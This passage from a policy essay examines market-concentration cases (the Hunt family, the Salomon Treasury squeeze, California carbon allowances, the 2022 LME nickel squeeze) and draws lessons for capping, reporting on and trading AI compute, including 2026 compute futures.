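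One judge, Howard Markey, dissented on the remedies. He pointed out that the family could hardly keep its total below 3 million bushels without central reports, which were part of the evidence against it. He also stressed that the Hunts had reported every trade on time and that the case was the first clear application of the limit to family trading. But the idea of applying limits to a family was not entirely new. A case record published by the CFTC (1969) concerns a family partnership accused of exceeding the limits in 1965 and 1966 under one man's trading plan.

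A simple solution to Markey's practical problem is to give the group one limit and let its members divide it. Each member can then check its own holdings against its share without knowing the others' trades.

### Salomon Brothers and the Treasury notes, 1991

The US Treasury borrows by auctioning bills, notes and bonds. When the Wall Street firm Salomon Brothers was a dealer in these auctions, no bidder could win more than 35% of an issue. Dealers could also submit bids for customers, each of whom had a separate 35% limit.

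The Treasury, SEC and Federal Reserve's *Joint Report on the Government Securities Market* (1992) explains how Salomon used the Treasury's method of dividing notes among bidders. When bids at the highest accepted interest rate exceeded the notes left to sell, each bidder at that rate received the same fraction of its bid, so a larger bid brought more notes. After Salomon bid for over 100% of an issue by a government-backed borrower in July 1990, the Treasury began ignoring any amount above 35% of an issue that one bidder sought at a single rate.

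In February 1991 Salomon submitted three bids at an auction of $9 billion of five-year US Treasury notes. Each was for 35% of the issue, the maximum allowed. One was in Salomon's own name and two were in the names of customers who had not authorised them. Salomon received 54% of the amount of each bid, which gave it about 57% of the issue. It then stopped confirmations of the purchases from going to the customers.

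An aggregation check nearly exposed the scheme. One of the false bids was in the name of Mercury Asset Management, an affiliate of the dealer S.G. Warburg, which had made its own bid of $100 million. Treasury officials noticed the connection and wrote to Mercury in April that they would treat the two firms as a single bidder. Salomon's head of government bond trading, Paul Mozer, persuaded Warburg that the bid was an honest mistake and asked it to let Salomon resolve the matter with the Treasury, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dealer Says Salomon Misled It on Improper Bid*. The officials had checked whether the two firms were related, but to catch the false bid they needed to check whether Mercury had made it.

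The squeeze followed the auction of two-year notes on 22 May. Salomon bid $4.2 billion for itself and took another $500 million through an inflated customer bid. It also failed to report the $590 million of notes it had bought in advance trading, which counted towards its limit. Its total of $5.29 billion was about 43% of the $12.25 billion issue.

Salomon and its customers together bought 94% of the notes in the auction. Most of this was legal, because one customer had authorised a bid of nearly $4.3 billion and another a bid of $1.5 billion. If Salomon had obeyed every rule, the same group could still have bought about 78% of the issue. The false bid increased the group's share, but the main weakness was that the limit applied to each bidder separately, not to a group of bidders.

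Many traders had sold the notes before the auction without owning any, and had to deliver them on 31 May. They could buy the notes or borrow them overnight. To borrow, a trader lends cash to someone who owns the notes, takes the notes as security and earns interest on the cash. When a particular note is scarce, the trader has to accept a lower rate. Salomon generally paid one to two percentage points less than the normal rate on the cash it received. On $1 billion, each percentage point was worth about $830,000 a month.

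The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1992) alleges that Salomon and unnamed others agreed to restrict how many notes they would lend or sell in June and July, and that together they controlled essentially all the notes available for lending. The futures-law test for traders acting together would have covered this corner by agreement, but the auction ceiling did not.

Jegadeesh (1993), in *Treasury Auction Bids and the Salomon Squeeze*, found that the notes' prices were significantly higher than estimated competitive prices for four weeks after the notes were issued. Across Treasury auctions in general, auction prices were on average slightly above the prices at which dealers would buy the same securities afterwards, so he did not find the large profits from rigging that press reports had claimed. The May squeeze therefore looks exceptional, which makes it better evidence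 of what a group can do with nearly all of an issue than of how often groups try.

Salomon paid $290 million to settle with the government, including $100 million for victims. American Banker reported that the SEC also sued Mozer and another former managing director over false bids totalling more than $15 billion between 1989 and 1991. Salomon's chairman and two other executives accepted penalties for failing to investigate promptly after learning of false bids in April 1991, a month before the squeeze.

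The reforms dealt with false names and scarcity separately. The Federal Reserve began spot-checking customers' bids, and customers who won more than $500 million had to confirm that the bids were theirs. More dealers could bid for customers, which reduced the market's dependence on a few large firms. The Treasury said it would sell more of any note that became acutely scarce for a long period, whatever the cause.

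This last reform was the most useful against squeezes because the Treasury could act without first proving who was working with whom. No regulator could do the same with compute at short notice unless a government had a large reserve of chips.

Ownership records can also miss temporary control. Merrick, Naik and Yadav (2004), in *Strategic Trading Behavior and Price Distortion in a Manipulated Market*, studied an attempted squeeze in British government bond futures in 1998. Some traders agreed to buy the bond that futures sellers would need to deliver, taking it just before the delivery date and selling it back just after. They controlled the bond at delivery with only brief exposure to its price, so the deals could escape normal reporting. Booking a month of compute from a cloud company gives the same kind of control, and a register of chip owners would not show it.

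### California's cap on carbon allowances

Futures limits and auction ceilings restrict how people acquire something. California's cap-and-trade programme restricts how much of it they may hold. Power companies, refineries and other large polluters must give the state one allowance for each tonne of greenhouse gas they emit, and anyone registered in the market can buy and sell allowances. The holding limit is 10% of the first 25 million allowances in the annual budget plus 2.5% of the rest. For a budget of 300 million, that is:

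(10% × 25 million) + (2.5% × 275 million) = 2.5 million + 6.875 million = 9.375 million

California's limit is about 3.1% of its allowance budget. The CFTC's formula for farm futures has the same structure but depends on open interest, while California's depends on supply. If the state cuts the budget to 200 million allowances, the limit falls to 6.875 million, regardless of how many people want to trade.

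Companies share one limit if one owns more than half of the other, and they decide how to divide it. Companies with smaller ownership links may have to disclose them, but each keeps a full limit. A 40% shareholder with strong influence over a company could therefore, together with that company, hold up to twice the limit unless someone proved that the two were working together. The CFTC's 10% threshold would cover that case, but it would also cover many investors who have no say over trading.

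The limit would be unworkable without an exemption for polluters, because a refiner that emits 12 million tonnes a year needs more allowances than the limit lets it hold. The state therefore lets polluters keep extra allowances in a special compliance account, up to an amount based on their reported emissions. They cannot take those allowances out again to sell them, so a refiner cannot use the exemption to hold extra allowances for trading.

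### One chip with four holders

Regulators must define "holder" before they can set a percentage cap on compute. For example, a financing vehicle, which is a company that investors set up to buy equipment, may own a chip and lease it to a specialist cloud company. A hyperscaler may then reserve the chip for several years, and an AI developer may run its models on it. Any of the four could plausibly be called the holder.

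Suppose a market has 100 units of compute, and six of them pass through this chain. The specialist cloud company also owns four units, which it rents to small customers. The hyperscaler owns 17 units, uses seven itself, and rents ten to the developer. The developer rents five more from another cloud company. It pays by the hour for all the compute it uses and reserves none of it.

| What the cap counts | Financing vehicle | Specialist cloud | Hyperscaler | Developer | Over 20% | Over 25% |
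|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | 6 | 4 | 17 | 0 | Nobody | Nobody |
| Chips operated | 0 | 10 | 17 | 0 | Nobody | Nobody |
| Capacity owned or reserved, minus what others have leased or reserved | 0 | 4 | 23 | 0 | Hyperscaler | Nobody |
| Capacity used | 0 | 0 | 7 | 21 | Developer | Nobody |
| Capacity reserved or used by the hyperscaler and developer as one group | – | – | 28 together | | The group | The group |

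Depending on who counts as one holder, the same chips can put nobody over the cap, or the hyperscaler, or the developer, or both of them together. The companies can also change the result by rewriting a contract. If the developer reserves the six units directly from the specialist cloud company, the hyperscaler's count in the third row falls from 23 to 17, which is under the 20% cap, even though the chips stay where they are and the developer runs the same models.

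If a rule counts each chip against only one holder, others who control the same chip can avoid the cap. Futures regulators avoid this problem by counting a position against everyone who controls it, even if the shares then add up to more than 100%. A compute regulator could similarly count a chip against anyone who can decide who uses it next month, including a hyperscaler that has reserved the chip and can rent it out again. A bank that could take the chips only after a default would not count as a holder until then.

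Several companies can have a stake in the same AI compute. Epoch AI notes that outside investors jointly own some of xAI's data centres, and that the same will be true of Hyperion, a data centre Meta is building. Microsoft rents capacity from specialist cloud companies and rents it out to its own customers. Epoch counts jointly owned chips as the technology company's. This rule is sensible for estimating who has compute, but Epoch applies it without strict legal or financial criteria, so a company facing a forced sale under a cap would probably dispute borderline cases.

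Guarantees, such as Nvidia's promise to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity until 2032, are harder to classify than leases. Nvidia controls none of that capacity as long as CoreWeave has enough customers, but could suddenly hold a lot of it in a slump. Counting the guarantee from the start would penalize Nvidia for helping a smaller cloud company grow. It makes more sense to count the capacity when Nvidia takes it over, and to require both companies to report the guarantee from the start.

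### Who would breach a real cap

Google owned about a quarter of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025 and used about half of its share to serve cloud customers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by then and that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data centre revenue. These estimates suggest that Microsoft owned about 2.7 million, not counting its smaller purchases from AMD.

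Investments make it harder to count holders. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after its restructuring in October 2025. Google held about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, according to court documents, but had no voting rights. Both stakes exceed the CFTC's 10% threshold but are well below California's 50%.

| Holder | Approximate H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of world total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
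| Google, all chips owned | 5 million | 25% | Over a 20% cap, about level with a 25% cap |
| Google, without cloud customers' use | 2.5 million | 12–13% | Under both |
| Google plus the chips Anthropic rents from Amazon | At least 5.5 million | 28% or more | Over both |
| Microsoft, Nvidia chips owned | 2.7 million | 14% | Under both |
| Microsoft plus OpenAI | 2.7–4.5 million | 14–22% | Possibly over 20% |

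The row for Google and Anthropic uses Epoch AI's estimate that Amazon was supplying Anthropic with 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents at two large sites. The range for Microsoft and OpenAI depends on how many of OpenAI's chips Microsoft already owned. Their combined share would have been about 22% if Microsoft owned none of them, and the same as Microsoft's share alone if it owned them all. Microsoft was one of OpenAI's main suppliers, so the combined share was probably below 20%.

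These figures are rough, and a 5% error in the estimate of Google's chips would decide whether a 25% cap forced it to sell some.

The shareholdings are also a poor guide to control. Google has no vote in Anthropic, which rents many of its chips from Amazon, one of Google's main competitors, so it would be implausible to treat Google as the holder of those chips under common control. Amazon has also invested in Anthropic, so the same chips might count toward both companies' caps. The contracts that set out who can use the chips and who can take them back are better evidence of control than the size of a stake. A regulator could still follow the Hunt court and look for shared reports, common financing and matching purchases.

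Even counting chips by who uses them is ambiguous. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on chips that OpenAI may have no power to move to other work. Epoch AI estimates that these chips could add as much as 25% to OpenAI's compute, which would raise its share of the world's operating compute from about 11% to nearly 14%. Amazon and Google also offer Anthropic's models to their customers, but Anthropic pays for the chips and records all of the revenue, so Epoch includes that compute in Anthropic's total. A cap based on accounting would treat these similar services differently, and either developer could change its count by changing who pays for the chips.

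The cap also needs to specify which market it covers. Microsoft holds well under 20% of all compute, but it would exceed a 20% cap on annual purchases of Nvidia chips if its share of those purchases matched its share of Nvidia's revenue.

### Whether own use should be exempt

Almost every large holder of compute could say it needs its chips. If a cap exempted chips that companies use themselves, a company could buy half the world's chips and stay within the limit by never renting any out. Google's counted share would fall from about 25% to the 12–13% it rents to others, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's would fall to almost nothing. The cap would mainly restrict cloud companies, which make compute available to everyone else.

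The case for exempting developers that will use the chips themselves is strongest when the cap is meant to stop speculation. A developer that books chips for a product launch has a real need for them, while a trader who books them only to resell at a higher price adds little to supply. Without an exemption, a fast-growing developer might have to turn away customers because it had reached an arbitrary limit. Commodity regulators grant hedge exemptions for much the same reason.

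Regulators also check hedging claims. A record published by the CFTC (1954) describes a complaint against a corn processor that held futures on about 3.65 million bushels in April 1952, when the limit was 2 million. The government alleged that only 207,000 bushels, or 6% of the position, were genuine hedging. Checking is much harder when a company really does use a great deal of the commodity, as Ferruzzi's soybean exemption in 1989 shows.

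Need is even harder to verify for compute. A corn mill can grind only so much corn, and a refinery's emissions are measured, but an AI developer can always use more compute to train a larger model, do more experiments or run its existing models longer on each problem. If it has 15% of the market and says it needs 30% next year, the claim is hard to disprove. Checking that the chips are busy does not help much, because the developer can fill them with work of little value.

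California's safeguard does little harm when it locks up a refinery's spare allowances, because the refinery will need them to cover its emissions. Applied to compute, it would also backfire, because it would keep a developer's spare chips off the rental market, which is what a company trying to raise rents would want. An exemption for compute should instead require the holder to offer idle exempt capacity to others at the market price.

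A cap on short-term reservations can reasonably include an own-use exemption if the exemption covers only signed customer contracts and training runs already under way, and expires after a few months. A cap meant to prevent lasting concentration should have no own-use exemption, because the exemption would allow one company to use most of the world's compute itself.

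## Positions no one can see in full, and the nickel squeeze of 2022

A regulator that has decided whose holdings to add together still has to find those holdings. Suppose a position limit is 100 contracts, and a trader holds 30 on an exchange and another 30 with each of four banks under private agreements. The trader has 150 contracts, but the exchange and the banks see only 30 each, and nobody can enforce the limit without knowing the total.

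Other traders need the total too. A merchant thinking of selling metal for delivery next month needs to know whether one buyer already has claims on most of the supply. If the claims are private, the merchant may find out only when the price jumps.

Amaranth split its natural gas position between two exchanges, both of which kept records. Most of the position at the centre of the 2022 London nickel crisis was held outside any exchange.

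### Tsingshan's short position

Tsingshan, a Chinese company, is the world's biggest producer of nickel and stainless steel. Its founder, Xiang Guangda, expected its growing output to push the nickel price down, so he sold nickel for future delivery. *From VW to JPMorgan, the unlikely cast behind nickel’s big squeeze* (Farchy, 2022) reported that this short position came to more than 150,000 tonnes. Only about 30,000 tonnes of it was in contracts on the London Metal Exchange (LME). The rest was in private deals with banks, including about 50,000 tonnes with JPMorgan.

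A bank that had agreed to buy nickel from Tsingshan at a fixed price would lose money if the price fell. It could sell futures on the LME to cancel that risk. The exchange could therefore see some of the selling Tsingshan had caused, but under the banks' names.

In a review of the crisis for the LME (2023), the consultancy Oliver Wyman found that one trader had spread its position across as many as 12 LME members, the banks and brokers that can trade directly on the exchange. Of the ten largest short positions, three were entirely private and five partly private. The review named no traders and put the largest short at 144,000 tonnes, slightly below Farchy's figure for Tsingshan.

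Very little metal was available to deliver against these contracts. Stocks in LME warehouses had fallen from 173,000 tonnes in mid-September 2021 to 80,000 on 24 February 2022, and three owners held 89% of them. Producers could not easily add to the stocks, because the LME accepts only nickel that is more than 99.8% pure, and half of the world's supply was nickel pig iron, an alloy containing 3–14% nickel.

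The concentrated stocks had at least one innocent explanation, although they look like preparation for cornering the market. Farchy reported that the trading company Glencore had at times controlled more than half of the available nickel. According to his source, Glencore bought it to supply customers after the cost of shipping nickel from Asia soared.

### Three days in March

A trader who has sold futures must deposit more margin as the price rises. On a short position of 150,000 tonnes, each $1,000 rise in the price per tonne adds $150 million in losses. A trader who cannot raise the cash has to buy contracts back, which pushes the price up further and leads to more margin calls.

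Russia, a major nickel producer, invaded Ukraine on 24 February, and traders feared that sanctions would cut off its metal. On 4 March, smaller producers and merchants began buying back their short positions. The table shows the price of the LME's most heavily traded nickel contract, which is for delivery in three months.

| London time | Price per tonne | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March, close | $29,130 | Smaller short sellers had been buying back contracts |
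| 7 March, 01:00 | $29,770 | Trading reopened after the weekend |
| 7 March, 07:00 | About $36,000 | Margin calls of $5.1 billion followed within the hour |
| 7 March, 19:00 | $50,300 | Trading closed |
| 8 March, 04:49 | $60,000 | LME staff in Hong Kong switched off automatic price controls |
| 8 March, 06:08 | $101,365 | The two main buyers stopped buying |
| 8 March, 06:33 | $80,010 | The price had fallen by a fifth in seven minutes |
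| 8 March, 08:15 | About $80,000 | The LME halted trading |

The rise on 7 March alone would have cost the holder of a 150,000-tonne short about $3.1 billion. Over 7 and 8 March, two clients missed more than $2 billion in margin payments on private deals. If a client stopped paying, its bank was left with the futures it had sold as a hedge, which lost money as the price rose. Banks and brokers therefore bought futures too. Firms whose clients had missed large payments accounted for nearly three quarters of members' buying for their own accounts.

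Hardly any sellers were left by the morning of 8 March. Short sellers bought back only about 1,400 contracts (8,400 tonnes) that morning, yet the price doubled.

Members had already paid nearly $16 billion in margin on their LME contracts. At the new prices, the exchange's clearing house, which guarantees every trade, would have had to ask for another $19.75 billion. The LME feared that several members would default, so at 12:05 it cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight, worth about $12 billion. The market stayed closed until 16 March.

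A cap on holdings of metal would not have prevented the nickel squeeze, because a trader needs no metal to sell futures. It would have applied to the three owners of the warehouse stocks, but not to Tsingshan's short position. A limit that applied only in the spot month would have missed the problem too, since the price spiked in a contract with three months left to run. The earlier cases supported limits mainly in the days before delivery. The nickel case supports the CFTC economists' argument for limits in earlier months as well, because a trader forced to close a huge position can disrupt the market.

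### Why nobody stopped it

Tsingshan's position was well within the legal limits. Outside the spot month, one trader could hold 80,200 contracts of six tonnes each, or about 481,000 tonnes. That was three times Tsingshan's position and more nickel than LME warehouses had ever held. On paper, the limits covered private contracts as well as exchange contracts, but a regulator who could see all of them would still have found no breach.

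The LME also had an accountability level of 6,000 contracts, above which it could ask a trader for an explanation. On 4 March, five of the ten largest short positions on the exchange exceeded it. The LME routinely questioned traders with large positions on a single delivery date, to detect attempts to corner that date, but not those with large totals across all dates. Oliver Wyman thought thorough questioning about those totals could have revealed the private positions behind them.

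The exchange also had reason to suspect it was seeing only part of Tsingshan's position. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that the LME's chief executive, Matthew Chamberlain, had learned in 2019 that the company made heavy use of private deals. In February 2022 the press reported that Tsingshan had a large short position. Chamberlain told the High Court that the part visible on the exchange had not been worrying enough to justify asking for more information. The LME received data on the full position only several days after it cancelled the trades.

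The banks knew more than the exchange did, and the trade publication Fastmarkets asked in *Accountability still in question over LME nickel saga* why none of them had alerted it sooner. But even JPMorgan's deals covered only about a third of the total, so a warning from one bank would have understated the danger.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) concluded that the interaction between private positions and the exchange was the largest cause of the price swings. It also blamed the LME's controls. Price bands were supposed to reject trades too far from recent prices, but staff treated them mainly as a defence against typing errors and faulty software. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025), junior staff in Hong Kong suspended the bands without telling senior managers, and sent routine emails about the price rises to mailboxes that nobody checked overnight. The FCA fined the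 LME £9.2 million.

The price had already doubled before the exchange turned off its price bands at 4:49 a.m., so hidden positions and weak limits caused most of the rise up to then. The lack of controls was at least partly to blame for the jump from $60,000 to $101,365. Most of the traders Oliver Wyman consulted thought better controls would have slowed the rise, but they disagreed about whether the price would have ended up lower.

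### The cancelled trades in court

Elliott Associates, an American hedge fund, had bought options to buy nickel at $23,000–27,000 a tonne and sold nickel at much higher prices on the morning of 8 March. It said the cancellation had cost it $456 million in profit. Males (2024) explained in *R (Elliott Associates) v London Metal Exchange* that English law protects an exchange acting as a regulator from claims for damages unless it has acted in bad faith or violated human rights. Elliott did not allege bad faith, so its claim for money depended on showing that the LME had unlawfully taken its property.

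The High Court rejected the claim in November 2023, as did the Court of Appeal in October 2024. In January 2025 the Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal, and three other groups of traders dropped their claims, according to the LME's *Judicial review*. The judges decided only whether the LME had acted lawfully on the day, not whether it should have prevented the crisis.

The cancellation may still make future squeezes harder to end. Elliott was selling when almost nobody else would, and new sellers end a squeeze. Traders who expect an exchange to cancel their profits have less reason to sell next time.

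The power to cancel also came from the exchange's own rules. In *Elliott Associates and Jane Street v London Metal Exchange*, High Court judges Swift and Bright (2023) stressed that these rules bind traders only because traders accept them by contract. Companies that lease AI chips privately have accepted no such rules, so a government that wanted to suspend or cancel compute contracts in a crisis would need a law allowing it.

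### The reforms up to 2026

The LME began by requiring its members to report large private positions every week. It also limited how far prices could move in a day, initially to 15%.

In 2025 the LME introduced temporary rules for traders with dominant positions close to delivery, and it made them permanent in March 2026. Under the rules, the exchange compares a trader's position for delivery up to the next main monthly date with the metal in LME warehouses. A trader with a large enough share must lend to the market, which means selling metal for an early date and buying it back for a later one at a restricted price. The strictest terms start at 90% of the available stock. If the warehouses hold 10,000 tonnes, a trader with a position of 9,000 has to lend on those terms, and one with 15,000 may not add to its position.

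These rules let a trader keep a large position but make it hard to profit from other traders' desperation. But they apply only to buyers, so they would not have restrained Tsingshan.

The LME judged in its *Decision Notice on Amendment to Lending Rules* (2026) that the temporary rules had worked well when stocks were low and had not distorted prices. This was a general judgment across metals as different as tin and aluminium. It is encouraging, but the LME wrote the rules itself, and a calm market does not show what would have happened without them.

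Some traders told the LME that owners could make their positions look smaller by moving metal out of its official storage system. The exchange replied that it could not count that metal because it had no reliable way to identify the owners. Other traders feared the rules would discourage people from bringing metal into the warehouses.

On 6 July 2026, responsibility for setting position limits passed from the FCA to the exchanges. The limits now cover only 14 critical contracts, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Financial Conduct Authority policy statement* (2025), and the LME's six main metals are among them. The LME cut the nickel limits sharply.

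| Nickel, in contracts of six tonnes | March 2022 | From July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in the spot month | 25,150 | 11,000 |
| Limit in other months | 80,200 | 14,000 |
| Level at which the exchange may ask questions | 6,000 | 5,500 in the spot month, 7,000 in other months |

The argument for the transfer is that an exchange knows its own market best and can adjust limits quickly. For example, the LME changed the level at which it may question tin traders twice within about a month in the summer of 2026. The argument against it is that the LME failed to follow up large positions in 2022, and that a company that earns fees from trading has a reason not to discourage large traders. Five months is too short to tell which matters more.

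The LME's new limits might not have stopped Tsingshan from building its 2022 position. The position totalled about 25,000 contracts, far above the new limit of 14,000, but the LME's list of contracts subject to the limits includes only exchange products. If private deals do not count, only about 5,000 of Tsingshan's contracts would have been subject to the limit, too few for the LME even to ask about them. As a producer, Tsingshan could also have applied for a hedge exemption.

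JPMorgan would have been easier to spot. If it had hedged its whole deal with Tsingshan on the exchange, it would have held about 8,300 contracts, enough for the LME to ask why. The weekly reports should then have revealed the client behind those contracts and the client's deals with other members. So the reports would probably have done more than the lower limits to expose the danger.

The position reports still have gaps. Traders who are not members cannot report private positions directly, so a deal between two of them can escape notice. The reports also depend on members identifying the right client. On 3 July 2026, three days before the new limits took effect, LME's *Commodity Position Reports and End Client Reporting* (2026) set out what the exchange expected of members.

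### What a compute regulator would need to know

Companies trade most AI compute by private contract, so a compute regulator would start out knowing less than the LME did in 2022 and would have trouble even choosing a cap. Epoch AI's 90% range for the compute Google DeepMind was using at the end of 2025 is about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or 6–16% of the world's operating total. With estimates that rough, nobody could tell whether the company was over a 10% cap. A regulator would therefore need companies to report their holdings before it could set or enforce a limit.

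A basic reporting system might look like this:

| What to report | Who reports it | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned and running, by type and region | Owner | Every quarter |
| Capacity rented or reserved, with start and end dates | Both sides of the contract | Every month |
| Capacity promised to customers but not yet installed | Seller | Every month |
| Options and guarantees to take capacity | Both sides of the contract | On signing and on use |

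Reports from both sides let the regulator catch mistakes. If a cloud company reports renting 100,000 chips to a developer and the developer reports 60,000, the regulator knows to ask about the difference. Each company would also have to name its parent, so the regulator could add up holdings across the corporate group.

The third row is there because of Tsingshan. A cloud company that has promised 30,000 chips for January but installed only 10,000 is in a similar position to a short seller. If its new chips arrive late, it has to rent 20,000 from competitors at whatever price they ask. Under a cap on owned chips, this company would count as a small holder, although it could set off a squeeze.

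Monthly reports should reveal most dangerous positions as they build up, since Tsingshan built its position well before March 2022 and new AI chips take weeks or months to install. Even weekly reports would be too slow once a panic had started, because the nickel price more than tripled in three trading days. If exchanges begin to trade compute futures on a large scale, traders whose contracts are close to settlement should report daily.

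Ownership of AI compute is so concentrated that reports from a few dozen cloud companies and developers would cover most of the market, so in this respect a regulator's job would be easier than in metals. The regulator could exempt anyone with fewer than, say, 20,000 chips. Foreign customers would be harder to reach, but a regulator could get information about them from cloud companies, as the London Metal Exchange does about companies like Tsingshan from the banks and brokers that serve them.

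Regulators may act slowly even when they know about a large position, as American officials did with the Hunts' silver and Ferruzzi's soybeans. A reporting system should therefore set a level of holdings at which the regulator must investigate, rather than letting the regulator decide whether a position looks worrying.

### The costs of disclosure

Companies would object that the reports expose commercial secrets. A developer's reservations could reveal when it plans to train its next model and how large the model will be. Rivals could use that information, and so could a cloud company negotiating a new lease with a customer that has no other supplier.

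Publicity can also make a squeeze worse, as the nickel crisis shows. After the press reported in February that large short sellers were in trouble, other traders became wary of selling because they expected the short sellers to have to buy at almost any price. On the night of 7 March, a report that an LME member had missed a margin payment added to the pressure. If the exchange had published Tsingshan's full position by name, the squeeze might have started earlier.

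This is a strong argument against publishing individual positions, but not against reporting them confidentially to a regulator. Secrecy did not protect Tsingshan, because rumours about its position spread while the exchange still lacked the facts.

Disclosure could also help suppliers keep prices high. Suppose a cloud company can earn an extra $10 million a week by quietly undercutting its rivals. If they take six months to notice and match the discount, it earns an extra $260 million or so. If a public register lets them respond after a week, it earns only $10 million and may not cut its price at all. The danger is greatest where there are few suppliers, as in cloud computing and memory chips.

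Publishing only totals reduces this danger but does not remove it. In a region with two suppliers, each can subtract its own capacity from the total to learn the other's. A regulator should therefore publish totals only for regions or chip types with several suppliers, and only after a delay of perhaps three months. Customers would learn less about next month's supply, but the regulator would still have each company's current figures, which it needs to enforce a cap.

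## Compute futures and limits on contracts settled against a thin price index

Most of the compute futures that exchanges proposed in 2026 involve no delivery. They pay out against an index that a data company calculates from GPU rental prices. If only a few rentals go into the index, a trader may be able to profit by moving it without cornering the market. A regulator who knew every position in these futures could therefore still have reason to distrust the settlement price.

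### The race to list compute futures

CME Group (2026) announced in May 2026 that it would launch futures based on the indexes of Silicon Data, a data company backed by the trading firm DRW. These indexes track on-demand rates, the prices customers pay to rent chips without a long commitment. Two rivals announced plans the same month, according to press releases listed by the law firm Willkie (2026). The exchange operator ICE teamed up with the index company Ornn, and Architect Financial Technologies said it would open a compute exchange after acquiring a licensed exchange.

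In August, CME Group (2026) set a launch date of 5 October for two contracts, one on Nvidia's H100 chip and one on the newer B200. Each contract covers one month's rental of one chip, or 730 GPU-hours according to EconoTimes' *Hyperbolic CEO Proposes Market for Reselling Unused GPU Capacity* (2026). The contracts would let traders take positions up to three years ahead.

CME missed its planned October listing date. On 21 September the CFTC extended its review by 45 days because the contracts raised "novel or complex" issues, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026). 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫* (2026) reports that the agency then asked for more time, and that CME agreed on 4 November to extend the new 9 November deadline by another 60 days, provided that no other regulated exchange listed a similar contract in the meantime. The review now runs until 8 January 2027.

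CME had commercial reasons for that condition, since traders tend to gather on whichever exchange is already busy. *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reported that CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, had already objected in August to the length of the review when Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on future events, offered a similar product. US law normally lets an exchange list a new contract by certifying that the contract follows the rules. An exchange competing to launch first has little incentive to find fault with its own product, which is a good reason for the CFTC to check these contracts itself.

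The first compute futures on an EU-regulated venue began trading on 3 December 2026, on a market authorised in Cyprus. Compute Desk (2026), the start-up that provides the indexes, describes four cash-settled contracts, on Nvidia's H100, H200, B200 and B300 chips. Only professional traders can use them. Nodal Exchange, which announced its own US compute futures in September, plans to use the same family of indexes. Nodal and Architect were both still seeking approval in mid-November, according to *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures* (Srinivasan, 2026).

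### What the CFTC wanted to know

The law forbids exchanges from listing contracts that are "readily susceptible to manipulation". Under CFTC guidance, a cash-settled contract should have a settlement price that is reliable, public, timely and drawn from a reasonably liquid market. The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), issued in August, suggests that compute may not yet qualify. It cites the private deals and uneven prices described earlier, as well as dominant firms that may have enough pricing power to manipulate the market.

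The market for compute is large, but its size is a poor guide to how hard it is to move an index, because most installed compute never changes hands at a price that an index company can see. The request quotes an estimate by the economist Federico Bandi that the compute installed by the end of 2025 provides services worth $430 billion to $1.3 trillion a year, or 1.4–4% of US GDP. If the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then ran all year, that would be about $2.45 to $7.40 per hour each. The lower figure is much closer to what customers had been paying for H100s.

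Several of the CFTC's questions concern this gap. The agency asked whether it should allow a contract to settle against data it cannot observe or verify. It asked how to stop a cloud provider from manipulating an index by changing its advertised price, by steering rentals towards or away from a marketplace the index tracks, or by refusing to do deals while the index company is collecting prices. It also asked how many transactions and separate contributors an index should have.

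The CFTC also raised an older concern, corners and squeezes. It asked how much compute counts as deliverable supply, and how exchanges should estimate it when they consider position limits or accountability levels. A cash-settled contract involves no delivery, so the answer depends on what the estimate is for. Suppose a million H100s are running, but the index reflects the rental of only 5,000. A limit of 25% of all the chips, the CFTC's ceiling for physical commodities, would let one trader hold 250,000 contracts and gain $18.25 million from a 10-cent rise in the index. A limit of 25% of the chips in the index would allow 1,250 contracts and a gain of $91,250 from the same rise. Only the second limit is related to the cost of moving the price.

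*CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports that the agency received more than 100 responses. Andrawes Bahou, chief executive of Compute Desk, warned that someone would very probably manipulate indexes based on on-demand and short-term rentals, because these markets are small, thinly traded and cheap to move. His company sells a rival index based on long reservations, so he had an interest in saying so, but the argument is still sound. Long reservations are bigger deals and more expensive to fake, but there are fewer of them, so a single unusual one can affect the index more.

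The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which supports compute futures, told the CFTC that without an American market, trading might move to scattered platforms or abroad. The launch in Cyprus a few weeks later gives this some support, although nobody yet knows whether many people will trade there. The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, also wants a market, and said in August that the United States could not win the AI race without one, according to Mondaq's *CFTC Seeks Comment On Listing Of Compute Derivatives* (2026). His support makes the second delay more telling than it would be from a hostile regulator.

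Kelly Littlepage, the founder of OneChronos, doubts that compute is a commodity. His company is seeking approval for a marketplace built around the differences between compute orders. According to Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5*, a company hedging its rent on H200s in one region may get little protection from a contract on H100s or B200s rented elsewhere. If its rent rose by 50 cents an hour while the index rose by 10 cents, the futures would cover only a fifth of the increase.

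Compute futures also lack a check that limits the price of wheat futures. If wheat for delivery in March costs much more than wheat today plus storage, merchants can buy wheat now, store it and sell the futures, which narrows the difference. GPU-hours can't be stored, so the price of a March contract depends on what traders expect rents to be in March, plus a reward for taking risk.

### Moving the index instead of cornering the chips

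A trader who bought 10,000 of CME's proposed contracts, covering 7.3 million GPU-hours, would gain $730,000 for each 10-cent rise in the index. Suppose the index stands at $2.50, and renting 100,000 GPU-hours while the index company is collecting prices would push it to $2.60. Those hours amount to about 137 chips for a month, which is tiny by the standards of the large AI companies.

The trader pays $260,000 for the hours, and the scheme makes a profit of $470,000 even if they all go unused. It does this without forcing any seller of futures to find chips or any customer to go without them.

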